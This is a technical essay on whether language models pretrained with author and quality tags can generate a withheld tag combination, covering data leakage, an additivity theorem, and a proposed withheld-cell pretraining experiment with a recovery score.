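The concern that leakage inflates pretrained models' scores on such tests comes largely from Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*. They examined COGS, a benchmark in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. In its training set, "hedgehog" occurs only once, as the subject of a sentence, and the test uses it as an object. This is a fair test for a model trained only on COGS, but T5, the model they studied, had already trained on a trillion tokens of web text, which almost certainly included sentences with "hedgehog" as an object.

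They compare this to a well-known experiment in which children hear the made-up word "wug" and have to give its plural. If the experimenter had used "slug", a correct answer would prove little, because the child might remember hearing "slugs".

Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the test words with strings absent from T5's pretraining data, such as "bahufowu", and fine-tuned T5 again. Accuracy fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%. When they used new tokens instead of strings of letters, accuracy fell to 32% or lower.

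They conclude that earlier results overestimated how well pretrained models generalise, but one of their control tests complicates this. It used the new words in the same grammatical position as in training, so the model had nothing to recombine. With the made-up strings, T5 scored 70% to 78% on this control and 74% to 80% on comparable items with the word in a new position, so the new position caused no extra difficulty. Most of the drop seems to come from T5 handling unfamiliar words worse, and there is little sign that it had relied on having seen "hedgehog" as an object in pretraining.

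The new tokens caused a problem with recombination. In the best version, T5 scored 79% in the familiar position and only 37% in the new one. But pretraining itself may be responsible, because a smaller T5 with no pretraining reached 75% on the full test with new tokens, while the fully pretrained version reached 28%. If a developer adds tags as new tokens to a finished model and the model fails to combine them, the cause may be that the tokens are new. Tags that are present from the start of pretraining may not have this problem.

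Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, later ranked six kinds of model, some of them pretrained, on 18 tests drawn from four datasets, including COGS. The tests mostly ranked the models differently, but their rankings agreed more when the researchers carefully controlled which words a test used. This suggests that the choice of words can distort comparisons between models, but the study doesn't measure how much earlier exposure raises a pretrained model's score. Checking for that exposure directly is often impractical, and *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges that it is hard to ensure a pretrained model was never trained on a supposedly unseen combination.

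For authorship tags, leakage makes the withheld combination a poor stand-in for the superhuman one. High-quality human writing can still reach the model through quotations, bylines and filtering errors, whereas there is no superhuman writing by humans to leak in.

### One zero, two explanations

In a table of tag counts, high-quality human writing that an experimenter removed and AI writing from 1950 both have a count of zero. A model that had only the tags and the documents under them might be unable to tell these cases apart. But a language model also learns about the world from the remaining documents. If the experimenter removes every good human novel, the corpus will still contain reviews, biographies and prize announcements that show such novels exist. Other documents make it clear that chatbots did not exist in 1950.

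Image researchers have tested whether a language model can use such knowledge to separate possible pairs from impossible ones. Mancini, Naeem and colleagues (2021) found in *Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* that methods for recognising unseen pairs did much worse when the candidate answers included impossible ones. Kim, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) therefore used Vicuna-13B, a small open language model, to classify pairs as possible or impossible in *Feasibility with Language Models for Open-World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*. For one set of images, it classified 71% of the real pairs as possible and 89% of the others as impossible. For a set of shoe images, the figures were 94% and 46%. The paper also describes a language model that answered that "dark fire" does not exist, although one of the image sets includes it, and then accepted the pair when given related ones such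 as "dark lightning".

These figures come from a model that is weak by current standards, and frontier models would probably do better. The scoring also has the same ambiguity as the tag counts, because it treats every pair outside the annotated list as impossible, including pairs that exist but are missing from the list.

Even if a model has learned that the withheld documents exist, it may not write one when asked. Hubinger and colleagues consider removing text from a corpus to make the model assign some condition a higher probability, and they warn that the model might "start predicting your filtering process" instead. A model that has learned that good human writing never gets through the filter could respond as if the tags "human author, high quality" had been put on an AI text by mistake, or it could write what a good human author would write. The training data fit both responses equally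 well.

The filter also affects tag readouts. Mahajan and colleagues point out that a classifier trained in the ordinary way gives zero probability to groups it never saw. A model trained on the filtered data has learned that high quality always comes with an AI author. When it predicts the tags of an excellent human essay, it may therefore label the essay as AI, even if it would respond perfectly to a request for the withheld pair. To correct for this, an experimenter can score the essay under each pair of tags and set each pair's prior probability by hand instead of taking it from the training counts.

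## When the combinations seen determine the one withheld

Scoring an essay under a withheld pair of tags helps only if the model responds correctly to that pair. The training loss does not constrain that response, so something else has to connect the withheld pair to the pairs seen in training. One candidate is additivity, the assumption that each tag contributes separately to the log-probability of a text and the pair adds nothing further. Mahajan and colleagues prove which withheld pairs the seen pairs determine if additivity holds.

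### One term for each tag

Write x for a text, a for its author value and q for its quality value. Additivity means that:

log p(x | a, q) = f(x, a) + g(x, q) − log Z(a, q)

The function f measures how well the text fits the author value, and g measures how well it fits the quality value. The normaliser Z makes the probabilities of all texts add up to 1. It depends on the tags but not on the text, so for given tags it doesn't change how probable one text is relative to another.

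Mahajan and colleagues call this an additive energy distribution, where an energy is one of these scores with its sign reversed. Each energy can be any function of the text, as long as the normaliser is finite. They also assume full support, meaning that every possible text has a probability above zero under every combination of tags.

Additivity can hold even when two tags affect the same words. One of the paper's examples is a set of online comments labeled for toxicity and demographic identity. The same wording can reflect both labels, but one function can still check for toxicity and another for identity, and a comment is probable if it fits both. Additivity rules out effects that come only from the combination, such as a kind of joke that good human writers make but that neither human authorship nor high quality makes more likely by itself.

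In one important case, additivity holds by construction. Suppose the quality grade comes from a program that sees only the text and whose grades are slightly random. Bayes' rule then gives:

p(x | a, q) = p(x | a) × p(q | x) / p(q | a)

The first factor depends on the text and the author, the second depends on the text and the grade, and the last does not depend on the text. Author and grade are therefore independent given the text. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) and *Compositional Generative Modeling from Decentralized Data* (2026) both assume this kind of independence for the attributes they study. It would not hold if graders knew who wrote a text and marked AI writing more harshly, or if the quality tag were based on sales or prizes.

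### The two-by-two rule

Take two authors and two grades, with high-quality human writing withheld. Adding the scores for (human, ordinary) and (AI, high) and subtracting those for (AI, ordinary) cancels everything except f(x, human) + g(x, high), which is the score of the withheld cell. In terms of probabilities:

p(x | human, high) ∝ p(x | human, ordinary) × p(x | AI, high) / p(x | AI, ordinary)

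The rule reweights each text in ordinary human writing by how much more probable that text is in good AI writing than in ordinary AI writing.

Suppose a text consists of a single yes/no feature, such as whether it has section headings. The probability of a yes is 0.20 for ordinary human texts, 0.80 for good AI texts and 0.50 for ordinary AI texts.

| | Human, ordinary | AI, high | AI, ordinary | Rule | Scaled to sum to 1 |
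|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.50 = 0.32 | 0.50 |
| No | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.32 | 0.50 |

Among AI texts, going from ordinary to high quality multiplies the odds of headings by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. If the effects are additive, the same factor applies to human texts, and their odds go from 1:4 to 1:1.

The rule applies to whole texts, and real texts have many features. Even if additivity holds exactly, the rule can fail for a single feature because the other features vary with it. A heading count that differs from the rule's prediction therefore does not refute additivity.

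Adding an interaction term θ to the model changes the log-odds of headings by θ, but only when the tags are human and high. The odds in the withheld cell become e^θ instead of 1. The probability of headings there is 0.90 if θ is 2.2 and 0.10 if θ is −2.2, and other values of θ give every other probability between 0 and 1. The training loss is the same for every θ because θ doesn't affect the three seen cells. A negative θ is plausible, since good human essayists may leave out the headings that good AI systems add.

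Three cells of a two-by-two grid therefore can't reveal whether there is an interaction. A larger grid allows a partial check, because the experimenter can measure the interaction directly wherever two authors and two grades occur in all four pairings. Finding no interaction there makes additivity more believable for the missing cell but does not prove it.

### The theorem and its proof

To cover grids of any size, Mahajan and colleagues turn each cell into a list of zeros and ones, with a slot for every tag value. If the slots are human, AI, ordinary and high, the withheld cell is (1, 0, 0, 1). An affine combination multiplies such lists by weights that sum to 1, some of which may be negative, and adds the results. The discrete affine hull of the seen cells contains every cell whose list is an affine combination of theirs. The withheld cell is in the hull, because:

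(1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

These are the cells of the two-by-two rule, with weights +1, +1 and −1.

The theorem states that if the true distribution of text given tags and the model's distribution are both additive, and the two match exactly in every seen cell, then they also match in every cell of the hull.

The proof is short. Let s(x, z) be the true total score of text x in cell z, that is, f plus g, and let ŝ(x, z) be the model's. In a seen cell the two log-probabilities are equal, so the scores can differ only by the difference between the log-normalisers:

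ŝ(x, z) = s(x, z) + C(z)

C(z) is the same for every text. A cell's total score is the sum of the terms whose slots contain a 1, so an affine combination of cells gives the same combination of scores. For a cell z′ in the hull, with weights α_z on the seen cells:

ŝ(x, z′) = Σ α_z ŝ(x, z) = Σ α_z s(x, z) + Σ α_z C(z) = s(x, z′) + constant

The constant doesn't depend on the text, so scaling each distribution to sum to 1 removes it, and the two distributions are the same. The model's f and g don't have to match the true ones separately, because only their sums matter.

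Because the rule combines log-probabilities, the distribution it predicts for a hull cell is generally not a mixture of documents from the seen cells. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with four round clouds of points centred on (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), with the last withheld from training. The rule correctly puts the missing centre at (−1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1). A mixture of the three seen clouds would have almost no points there.

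A trained model never matches the seen cells exactly, and its errors carry over to the withheld cell. If the errors in the three seen log-probabilities were independent and had equal variance, the error in the withheld cell would have three times that variance.

### Chains of seen cells

For two tags, one can find the hull by drawing a graph instead of solving equations. The graph has a point for every author value and every quality value, and a line joins an author value to a quality value if training includes the cell that combines them. The seen cells determine a missing one exactly when a path connects its author value to its quality value.

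This agrees with the characterisation that Mahajan and colleagues prove in an appendix, although they draw the graph differently. They connect two seen cells if they share a tag value, and the hull is every pairing of an author and a quality that occur in the same connected group. They note that Dong and Ma (2022) used the drawing with authors on one side and qualities on the other for a related problem about additive functions.

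Suppose a corpus has a third author value for mixed human and AI work, and three grades. Training includes only these five cells:

| | Ordinary | Good | Superb |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | seen | | |
| **Mixed** | seen | seen | |
| **AI** | | seen | seen |

The path from human to superb runs through ordinary, mixed, good and AI. Adding and subtracting the cells alternately along it gives:

(human, ordinary) − (mixed, ordinary) + (mixed, good) − (AI, good) + (AI, superb) = (human, superb)

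Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only human and superb remain. The answer now depends on five estimated distributions instead of three, and on additivity across the whole grid.

Without a path, additivity does not determine the withheld cell. Suppose all human texts in training are ordinary and all AI texts are high quality. Choose any function k(x), add it to f(x, human) and subtract it from g(x, ordinary). The score of (human, ordinary) is unchanged because the two changes cancel, and the score of (AI, high) is unchanged because it uses neither term. The model is still additive and still exact on the training cells, but its score for (human, high) has changed by k(x). Mahajan and colleagues use this kind of shift to prove there is no guarantee beyond the hull. A model might still get such a cell right, but the data and additivity would not be the reason.

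A grid can have enough seen cells and still lack the path needed to determine a withheld one. With three authors and three grades, fixing every tag's separate effect takes at least 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 cells, and *Compositional Generative Modeling from Decentralized Data* defines a minimum coverage of this sort. But suppose the five cells are all four pairings of human and AI with ordinary and good, plus (mixed, superb). Every tag value occurs, but no path connects human to superb.

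Mahajan and colleagues show that if the seen cells are chosen at random, the hull soon covers the whole grid. With two tags, the number of cells needed grows only slightly faster than the number of values per tag. But the gaps in a real corpus are not random, because human and AI writing differ systematically in date, subject and quality.

With three or more tags, a path between values is no longer enough. Suppose a corpus contains ordinary human writing from 1990 and both ordinary and good AI writing from 2025. The hull of these three combinations includes good human writing from 1990 but not from 2025, because human authorship and the year 1990 always occur together in training, so their effects can't be separated. An experimenter who adds date tags therefore needs human and AI writing from the same years.

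### Human authorship with quality beyond any human

Because chess programs supply superhuman games, the value "beyond any human" is linked to AI, AI to high quality, and high quality to human. The empty cell is in the hull, and additivity gives a formula for it:

p(x | human, beyond) ∝ p(x | human, high) × p(x | AI, beyond) / p(x | AI, high)

If no AI system in a field has reached the superhuman grade, no lines carry that value and the theorem gives no answer. The theorem can therefore give a formula for superhuman work by a human only after AI systems have supplied superhuman examples, and those same examples make a predictor attribute such work to an AI.

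All additive models that fit the seen cells exactly make the same prediction for this cell. As with any empty cell, though, nobody can check that prediction against real documents.

Full support can fail even below the superhuman grade. If the grader has no randomness, each text always receives the same grade. No excellent text is then labelled ordinary, so p(x | human, ordinary) and p(x | AI, ordinary) are both zero for every excellent text, and the two-by-two rule divides zero by zero at exactly the texts the experimenter wants. The ordinary human documents contain no information about which excellent texts humans tend to write, so any distribution over excellent texts is compatible with the training data, even though additivity hasn't failed.

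A slightly random grader restores full support, but the information about the withheld cell then comes from grading mistakes. Suppose the grader labels one excellent text in a thousand as ordinary. The few excellent human essays it misgrades stay in the training data, and the rule reconstructs the withheld cell by giving them a very large weight. A careful experimenter would treat those essays as leakage and try to remove them.

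This no longer works at the superhuman grade. Texts beyond any human's ability have zero or nearly zero probability under human authorship, so the formula has almost nothing to reweight except human texts that the grader overrated. The argument that a text-only grader guarantees additivity also fails, because the identity behind it divides by p(q | a), the share of human documents with that grade, which is zero by the grade's definition.

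If the formula describes an imaginary, more capable human rather than a real human population, additivity assumes that superhuman work differs from merely strong work in the same way whether an AI or a human does it. This is doubtful. A chess engine may play better partly through habits that come from searching millions of positions, and the ratio p(x | AI, beyond) / p(x | AI, high) is higher for play that shows those habits, as well as for stronger play. The human term works against those habits, and the resulting compromise need not resemble how an exceptionally able person would play.

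Extending the formula to other fields relies on an even less certain assumption. If the superhuman grade occurs only in chess, an additive model with a tag for the field estimates the probability of a superhuman legal brief by taking the brief's probability as good human legal writing and multiplying it by a ratio learned from chess. That ratio is how much more probable the same brief is in superhuman AI chess than in strong AI chess. Both probabilities are practically zero, and no training document trained the model to get their ratio right.

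A weaker assumption does not determine the cell either. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) studies functions with terms for pairs of inputs as well as single ones. A model can then still generalize to some new combinations, but only if each pair they rely on occurred in training. For good human writing on law, a model could learn the pair of "human" and "high" from other subjects. No subject pairs "human" with "beyond any human", so training would not constrain a term for that pair.

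### What the data determine and what a transformer learns

Even for a withheld cell with a real answer and a truly additive distribution, the theorem does not predict what a language model will do, because it assumes that the model itself is additive. Ordinary pretraining can bring a model close to the true distribution in the seen cells, but it does not force the model to be additive. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, processes both tags together, so its output can depend on the pair in any way, including through the interaction θ from the example above.

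Mahajan and colleagues build the additive form into a classifier that predicts attributes, not a model that generates text. On a dataset of sentence pairs with one group removed from training, the additive classifier averaged 58.7% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 7.5% for ordinary training. Part of that difference comes from a separate correction for the missing group, without which the additive classifier got 30.4%. They leave a generative version to future work because it would need the normaliser Z, a sum over every possible text.

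For image generation, Gaudi and colleagues add a training penalty when the attributes aren't independent given the image. They found that ordinary training doesn't produce this independence, and that withholding some digit-colour pairs reduced the share of images matching the request from 99.98% to 33.14%. The form of the tags also affects the outcome. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports that training on coarse or incomplete information about the attributes makes image models worse at combining them.

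Language models have some linear structure that could help. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arranged models' log-probabilities in tables with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations. The tables had approximately low rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines this to mean that a weighted sum of the rows of a few basis prompts can reproduce any other row. The structure was absent at the start of pretraining but emerged early. With suitable weights, Golowich and colleagues could generate a coherent continuation of one prompt using only the model's outputs on unrelated nonsense prompts.

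Additivity is a much more specific claim, because it requires the row for "human, high" to depend on the rows for three particular headers, with weights of exactly +1, +1 and −1. Golowich and colleagues fitted their weights to the rows they wanted to reproduce, and their approximations used up to 500 dimensions, so the rows for four headers could easily be unrelated. Their result makes it more plausible that a model combines tags linearly, but it doesn't show that a model combines these tags additively.

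The two-by-two rule also gives a different distribution when applied token by token than when applied to whole texts. The obvious way to apply it during generation is to combine the three log-probabilities for each next token and rescale the resulting probabilities to sum to 1, but the rescaling at each step depends on both the tags and the words already written. Suppose an opening sentence suits both human authorship and high quality, but every continuation of it suits only one of them. The whole-text rule gives that opening a low probability because no complete text that begins with it scores well. The token-by-token version gives it a high probability, even though only poor continuations can follow. A transformer whose tags had perfectly separate effects on every next token could therefore still violate additivity for whole documents.

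An experimenter can still use the whole-text rule without the normaliser by comparing two texts. The model scores each text under the three seen headers, and the rule combines these scores to predict which text is more probable under the withheld header, and by how much. The model's own scores under that header may differ from the prediction, and the distribution of real high-quality human documents may differ from both. If the model departs from the rule, it has not learned an additive response. This is not necessarily a fault, because the model may have learned about an interaction from reviews and biographies left in the corpus that the three seen cells could not reveal.

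## How to build a pretraining run with a withheld combination

The two-by-two rule gives an additive model's response to a withheld pair of tags. Finding out how a transformer responds requires training one and measuring it. This section proposes an experiment to do that but reports no results from it, and the numbers are illustrative unless a source is named.

The grid has two authors (human and AI) and three quality grades (low, middle and high), which makes six cells. The main test withholds high-quality human writing (the cell "human, high"). The low and middle grades still occur with both authors, so the experimenter can use them to check for an interaction between the tags. The model has 1.6 billion parameters and trains on 60 billion tokens, 10 billion from each cell.

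### The corpus and its labels

The experimenter takes every document from the same few years, say 2023 to 2025, and uses the date labels to give each year the same mix of the six cells. Pages from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 are the safest source of human text, but nearly all AI text is more recent, so using them would let the model tell human from AI text by the period of the writing. The date stays out of the header because a third tag would multiply the number of cells.

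Web pages from those years need an authorship label. The best detector described earlier missed 3% of AI texts and wrongly flagged one human text in 9,687. If the detector misclassifies a good AI text as human, the text is removed with the withheld cell, which does little harm. If it flags a good human text as AI, the text stays in training under the wrong label. At 1,000 tokens per document, the withheld cell has ten million documents, and about 1,000 of them would stay in training at that error rate.

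The experimenter can also generate AI text, which makes its authorship certain. Several models from different developers should write it, so that the AI tag doesn't come to represent one model's habits. Their prompts should use the titles of the human pages, so that both sets cover the same topics. If the human pages were about gardening and the AI pages about software, the author tag would also indicate the topic. This first experiment leaves out texts written by a human with AI help.

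For quality, the experimenter could use the scorer that produced the grades Fan and colleagues used. It is a linear model fitted to 410,000 web pages that the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated from 0 to 5 for educational value. Its only input is the text, which helps additivity to hold. But educational value is a narrow kind of quality, and a scorer fitted to a language model's ratings may give higher scores to prose like that model's own. People who don't know who wrote each text should therefore grade a sample to check the scores.

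The experimenter adds a small random number to each score before applying the cut-off between grades, to avoid the division of zero by zero described earlier. Texts near the cut-off then appear under both grades, but texts far above it get only the higher grade, so the seen cells still determine little about the very best essays.

### The runs

The full-grid run trains on all six cells with their tags. The untagged run trains on the same documents in the same order, with blank tokens in place of the header. This follows Higuchi and colleagues, who left the header out of the loss so that their runs differed only in whether the header contained metadata. The markers around a header seem harmless, because a model that Fan and colleagues trained with an empty header had the same benchmark average, 46.7, as one trained without a header.

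The withheld run omits "human, high", which removes 10 billion tokens. Training on less text would by itself make the run's predictions worse, so the experimenter replaces the missing tokens with 2 billion tokens of new documents from each of the other five cells. The withheld run then trains on a fifth more text from each of those cells than the full-grid run does. This gives it a small advantage but keeps the two token budgets equal.

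In every tagged run, the experimenter also omits each tag from a random 10% of documents, so the model learns to handle headers with only one tag or none. The experimenter can then use such headers in the tests.

The experimenter then repeats the withheld run for each of the other five cells. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, used this rotation on review texts with tags for properties such as sentiment and topic. Their easiest protocol withholds one combination at a time and averages the results over all of them. For authorship tags, the separate results are more informative than the average. A model tested on "human, middle" has been trained on human writing of both lower and higher quality. Testing on "human, high" is different because the model has to extrapolate beyond the best human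 writing in its training data.

Zhong and colleagues accept any split in which every tag value still occurs in training. This condition does not guarantee the path of seen cells that additivity requires, but such a path always exists when only one cell is missing from this grid.

A university group with access to a cluster can do all these runs. Gao and colleagues needed 1,536 hours on H100 graphics processors to train a model of this size on 160 billion tokens, so 60 billion should take about 576. The full-grid run, the untagged run and six withheld runs, with three seeds each, come to 24 runs and about 13,800 hours, or 18 days on 32 processors.

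### Three ways to withhold a cell

The experimenter can withhold the combination by removing the good human essays, or by keeping them and removing one or both tags from each header.

| Method | Question it answers | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the documents | Can the model respond to a pair when it has seen neither the pair nor such texts? | It may combine the tags correctly but know too little about such writing |
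| Keep them with one tag | Can the model complete a header for texts it knows under one of the tags? | The missing tag becomes a signal |
| Keep them with no tags | Can the model connect writing it knows to a header it has never seen? | A model that ignores the header may appear to succeed |

If the experimenter keeps the "human" tag on the essays but removes their grade, a missing grade almost becomes a tag for high quality. Other human documents also lack a grade 10% of the time, which is 1 billion tokens each from the low and middle cells. The essays add 10 billion, so good writing makes up 83% of the human text without a grade. Even if half of the other human documents lacked a grade, good writing would make up 50% of that text, compared with one third of all human text.

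This method also makes the problem easier in principle. Human writing without a grade label is a mixture of low, middle and high grades, and the model has seen low-grade and middle-grade human writing under their own labels. It could infer what high-grade human writing is like by subtraction, without assuming that the tags are additive.

Removing both tags from the good human writing creates a worse version of the same confound. If each tag is missing independently from 10% of the other documents, only 1% of those documents have neither tag, so about 95% of all untagged text would be good human writing. A model that ignored the unfamiliar header "human, high" and wrote as if it had no header would then produce good human writing and pass the test. To prevent this, the experimenter has to remove both tags from much more of the other text. If half of that text had no tags, good human writing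 would make up 29% of the untagged text.

The third method is still useful for explaining why a model fails under the first. If the model fails when the documents are dropped but succeeds when it has read them without tags, it was probably missing knowledge of good human writing rather than the ability to combine the tags. The main runs drop the documents because this most closely matches the superhuman cell, for which no texts exist.

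### Withholding makes the tags correlated

In the full grid, a document's grade gives no information about its author. Once the experimenter drops "human, high", every high-quality document is by an AI. Cramér's V, a standard measure of association between two labels, is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are perfectly associated. Dropping the cell raises it from 0 to 0.41 in this grid.

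Because all the high-quality training text is AI-written, the author tag adds no information when the quality tag is "high". The model can therefore reach the lowest possible training loss while ignoring the author tag on high-quality text, and it may keep ignoring that tag when given "human, high".

Experiments on images suggest that this is a serious risk. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied whether image classifiers rely on traces of how a photograph was compressed. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then compressed each training image with either the setting for its class or a random one, varying the probability of using the class setting from 0 to 100%. As this probability rose, the compression setting became easier to read from the network's internal features,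 and changes in compression interfered more with its classification.

Strong correlations in the training images lowered accuracy on the original photographs but raised it on test images with the same correlation. Tests on the seen cells of a withheld run also have the same correlation as the training data, so a model can score very well on them even if it has stopped using the author tag for good writing.

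Stojnić and colleagues also selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs, in which the association between subject and camera settings was 0.396, 0.255 or 0.166. Camera settings consistently interfered most with models trained on the most correlated set. The withheld grid's value of 0.41 is close to the highest of these, but the measure depends on the number of categories, so the match is no reason to expect an effect of the same size. Compression also leaves traces inside the image, whereas both tags here are in a header. The image results still support the general point that networks use such correlations, and use them more when the correlations are stronger.

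Changing the proportions of the remaining cells can't remove the correlation. If the tags were independent, the share of "human, high" would equal the share of human text multiplied by the share of high-quality text. That product is above zero, but the "human, high" cell is empty. Reducing "AI, high" to 2% of the corpus would bring Cramér's V down to 0.14, but it would also leave the model little high-quality text to learn from, and all of that text would still be written by AI.

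### Whether to train on the tags

If the header counts toward the loss, the model learns to predict "high" or "middle" after "human". The withheld run contains millions of human headers, but none has "high" after "human", so training pushes the probability of that pair toward zero.

This may affect the text that follows, although in theory it should not. The loss has separate terms for the header and for the text given the header, and a user who supplies the header needs only the second. But the same network computes both, so any internal state that marks the header as nearly impossible may also influence the text. For example, the model might continue as it does after a corrupted header.

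Masking the header from the loss removes this pressure, but it also removes the tag readout. The experimenter can still score a text under each possible header, but this takes one pass per header and depends on how the model responds to the withheld header, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

Developers of large models have used both settings. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes headers that give each document's type, language, domain and source. The developers counted the headers toward the loss for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then kept them in the context but masked them from the loss. They reasoned that the model had probably learned to use the headers by then, so all further training could go into the text. This schedule would combine the drawbacks of both settings in a withheld-cell test, because the first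 phase would teach the model that the pair doesn't occur and the second would give it no more practice at reading out tags.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest putting a metadata block at a random point in the text, with the tags in random order, a layout designed for readout. Text before the block trains the model to predict without tags, the block trains it to estimate the tags from the preceding text, and text after the block trains it to write text that matches them. Some blocks come after 20 tokens and others after 2,000, so the model is trained to estimate the tags from openings of very different lengths.

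Because the tags appear in random order, the experimenter can measure the probability of either tag without specifying the other. If the author tag always came first, the model would learn the probability of each grade only given an author, and the experimenter would have to sum over both authors to get the probability of a grade by itself.

In the withheld run, the readout for a good human essay cannot be right, because training has taught the model that the correct pair, "human, high", does not occur. The model instead divides its probability among the pairs it has seen, mainly "AI, high" and "human, middle", and that split shows whether the essay's quality or its human style affects the readout more.

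This layout gives the model less training in following tags, because if the position is uniformly random, about half of all tokens come before their block and teach the model nothing about following them. Placing half of the blocks at the start would reduce that share to a quarter. The main runs should therefore use a masked header at the start, and a second pair of runs, one full-grid and one withheld, should use the random blocks and include them in the loss. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the position, the experimenter would need a further pair with the same random blocks masked.

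Hubinger and colleagues insist that tags be truthful in training but consider false tags harmless at test time. An experimenter can therefore put any header before any text when scoring it, as long as none of these test documents enters a later training corpus.

### A recovery score

The main measurement uses good human essays that the experimenter has kept out of every run. Each model predicts them, and the tagged models get the header "human, high". The recovery score is the share of the full-grid run's improvement over the untagged run that the withheld run achieves:

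recovery = (loss with no tags − loss of the withheld run) / (loss with no tags − loss of the full-grid run)

Suppose the loss is 3.00 with no tags, 2.90 for the full-grid run and 2.94 for the withheld run. Then:

recovery = (3.00 − 2.94) / (3.00 − 2.90) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6

A score of 1 means that the withheld run predicts the essays as well as if it had trained on that cell. A score of 0 means it does only as well as a model without tags, and a negative score means it does worse.

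These losses are only possible for short stretches of text, because a tag can save a good predictor only a limited amount. Let s be the cell's share of the corpus. Without a header, an ideal predictor's probability for a text is a weighted average over all cells, so it is at least s × p(text | cell). Therefore:

log p(text | cell) − log p(text) ≤ log(1/s)

For a cell with a sixth of the corpus, the limit on the header's total saving in loss is log 6, or about 1.8, whatever the text's length. A saving of 0.10 per token would reach that limit within 18 tokens. The losses in the example could be averages over the first ten tokens of each essay. Over an essay of 1,000 tokens, the header would save less than 0.002 per token. The perplexities of 13.2 and 13.3 that Gao and colleagues report for two of their models correspond to a difference in loss of about 0.008 per token, so ordinary variation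 between training runs could easily hide the effect of the tags. A real model can save somewhat more than the limit if it is bad at inferring the author and grade without the header, but the experimenter should still measure the loss on openings.

The score is also sensitive to noise. If each of the three losses has a standard error of 0.01, the recovery of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.12.

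A low score can have a cause unrelated to the tags. The untagged run trained on good human essays and the withheld run did not, so the withheld run may predict them badly because it has learned less about their subjects and style. To estimate this effect, the experimenter trains another untagged run without the cell. If its loss is 3.03, the header lowers the withheld run's loss by 0.09, compared with 0.10 in the full grid, and the score becomes 0.9. This second score is probably too high, because an untagged model that has never seen good human essays also assigns this kind of essay a lower probability, which leaves more for a header to correct. The experimenter should report both scores.

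### Telling the possible responses apart

A recovery of 0.6 is not enough to tell how the model responded to the header. If the withheld run also has a loss of 2.94 under "human, middle", the model may be treating "high" as "middle". The experimenter therefore also scores the essays under every seen header and samples new text under the withheld one.

| Response | Measurement that identifies it |
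|---|---|
| The tags compose | The essays have a lower loss under "human, high" than under any seen header, and new text passes checks for both tags |
| One tag wins | New text matches one tag about as often as in the full-grid run, but the other much less often |
| The model falls back on a similar seen cell | Texts get nearly the same probabilities under "human, high" as under one seen pair, such as "human, middle" |
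| The model ignores the tags | Texts get nearly the same probabilities under "human, high" as with no header, although seen headers still change them |
| The model reinterprets who is writing | New text fits some other kind of author, and further evidence of a human author changes it |

Each tag needs its own check, separate from the check for both. Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, used separate checks for Yelp reviews with a requested sentiment and length. One of their models, a fine-tuned GPT-2, got the length right in 95% of reviews, the sentiment in 64% and both in 59%. Its training data included every combination, so withholding did not cause the imbalance. An experimenter who saw such figures only for a withheld combination might conclude that the length tag had overridden the sentiment tag.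 The full-grid run shows how large the imbalance is when nothing is withheld.

The classifiers that perform these checks must train on all six cells. A classifier that has never seen good human writing may label it as AI, for the same reason that the withheld model's own readout does.

In the withheld run, "high" occurs only with "AI", so a model that follows the quality tag and a model that falls back on "AI, high" will write the same text. It is easier to distinguish a model that follows the author tag from one that falls back on "human, middle". If the model follows the author tag, the text should resemble the output for "human" with no grade, which mixes low and middle writing. If it falls back on "human, middle", the text should resemble the output for that combination alone. The headers with one missing tag make this comparison possible.

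Reinterpretation is the hardest response to identify. The model might treat "human, high" as a labelling mistake on an AI text, or as an AI's imitation of a gifted human, and in either case the output could read much like "AI, high". Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to have some doubt about its metadata if it suspects mislabelling, and they suggest overcoming this with further evidence. Here, that evidence could be a byline or the name of a magazine that publishes only human writers. If the model had doubted the tag, the extra evidence should move its output toward good human writing. But a byline may also help if the model had been ignoring the author tag, since it is a new clue about the author. The tests should therefore include bylines with no header, because only an effect beyond that of the byline alone suggests doubt about the tag.

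The experimenter can also check the tag readout partway through the generated text. If the model starts under "human, high" and then gives "AI" a probability of 95% in a new metadata block after 200 tokens, it is classifying its own text as AI-written. By itself, this is weak evidence, because the withheld model also tends to label real human essays of that quality as AI-written. The experimenter should therefore compare the readout with that for real essays of the same length.

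### Restoring a small part of the cell

Dose tests put a small random sample of the withheld cell back into training with its correct tags. For a cell of ten million essays, restoring 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% is about 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 essays.

The smallest dose is about as large as the leak from the authorship detector, which left around 1,000 good human essays in the corpus under the AI label. The restored essays have the right tags, so they should help more than the leaked ones. If recovery is 0.6 with nothing restored and 0.61 with 1,000 essays, a leak of that size probably doesn't explain the 0.6. If recovery jumps from 0.1 to 0.8, a few examples are enough to teach the model what the header means. Any good result from a supposedly empty cell would then be suspect, because a small undetected leak could have produced it.

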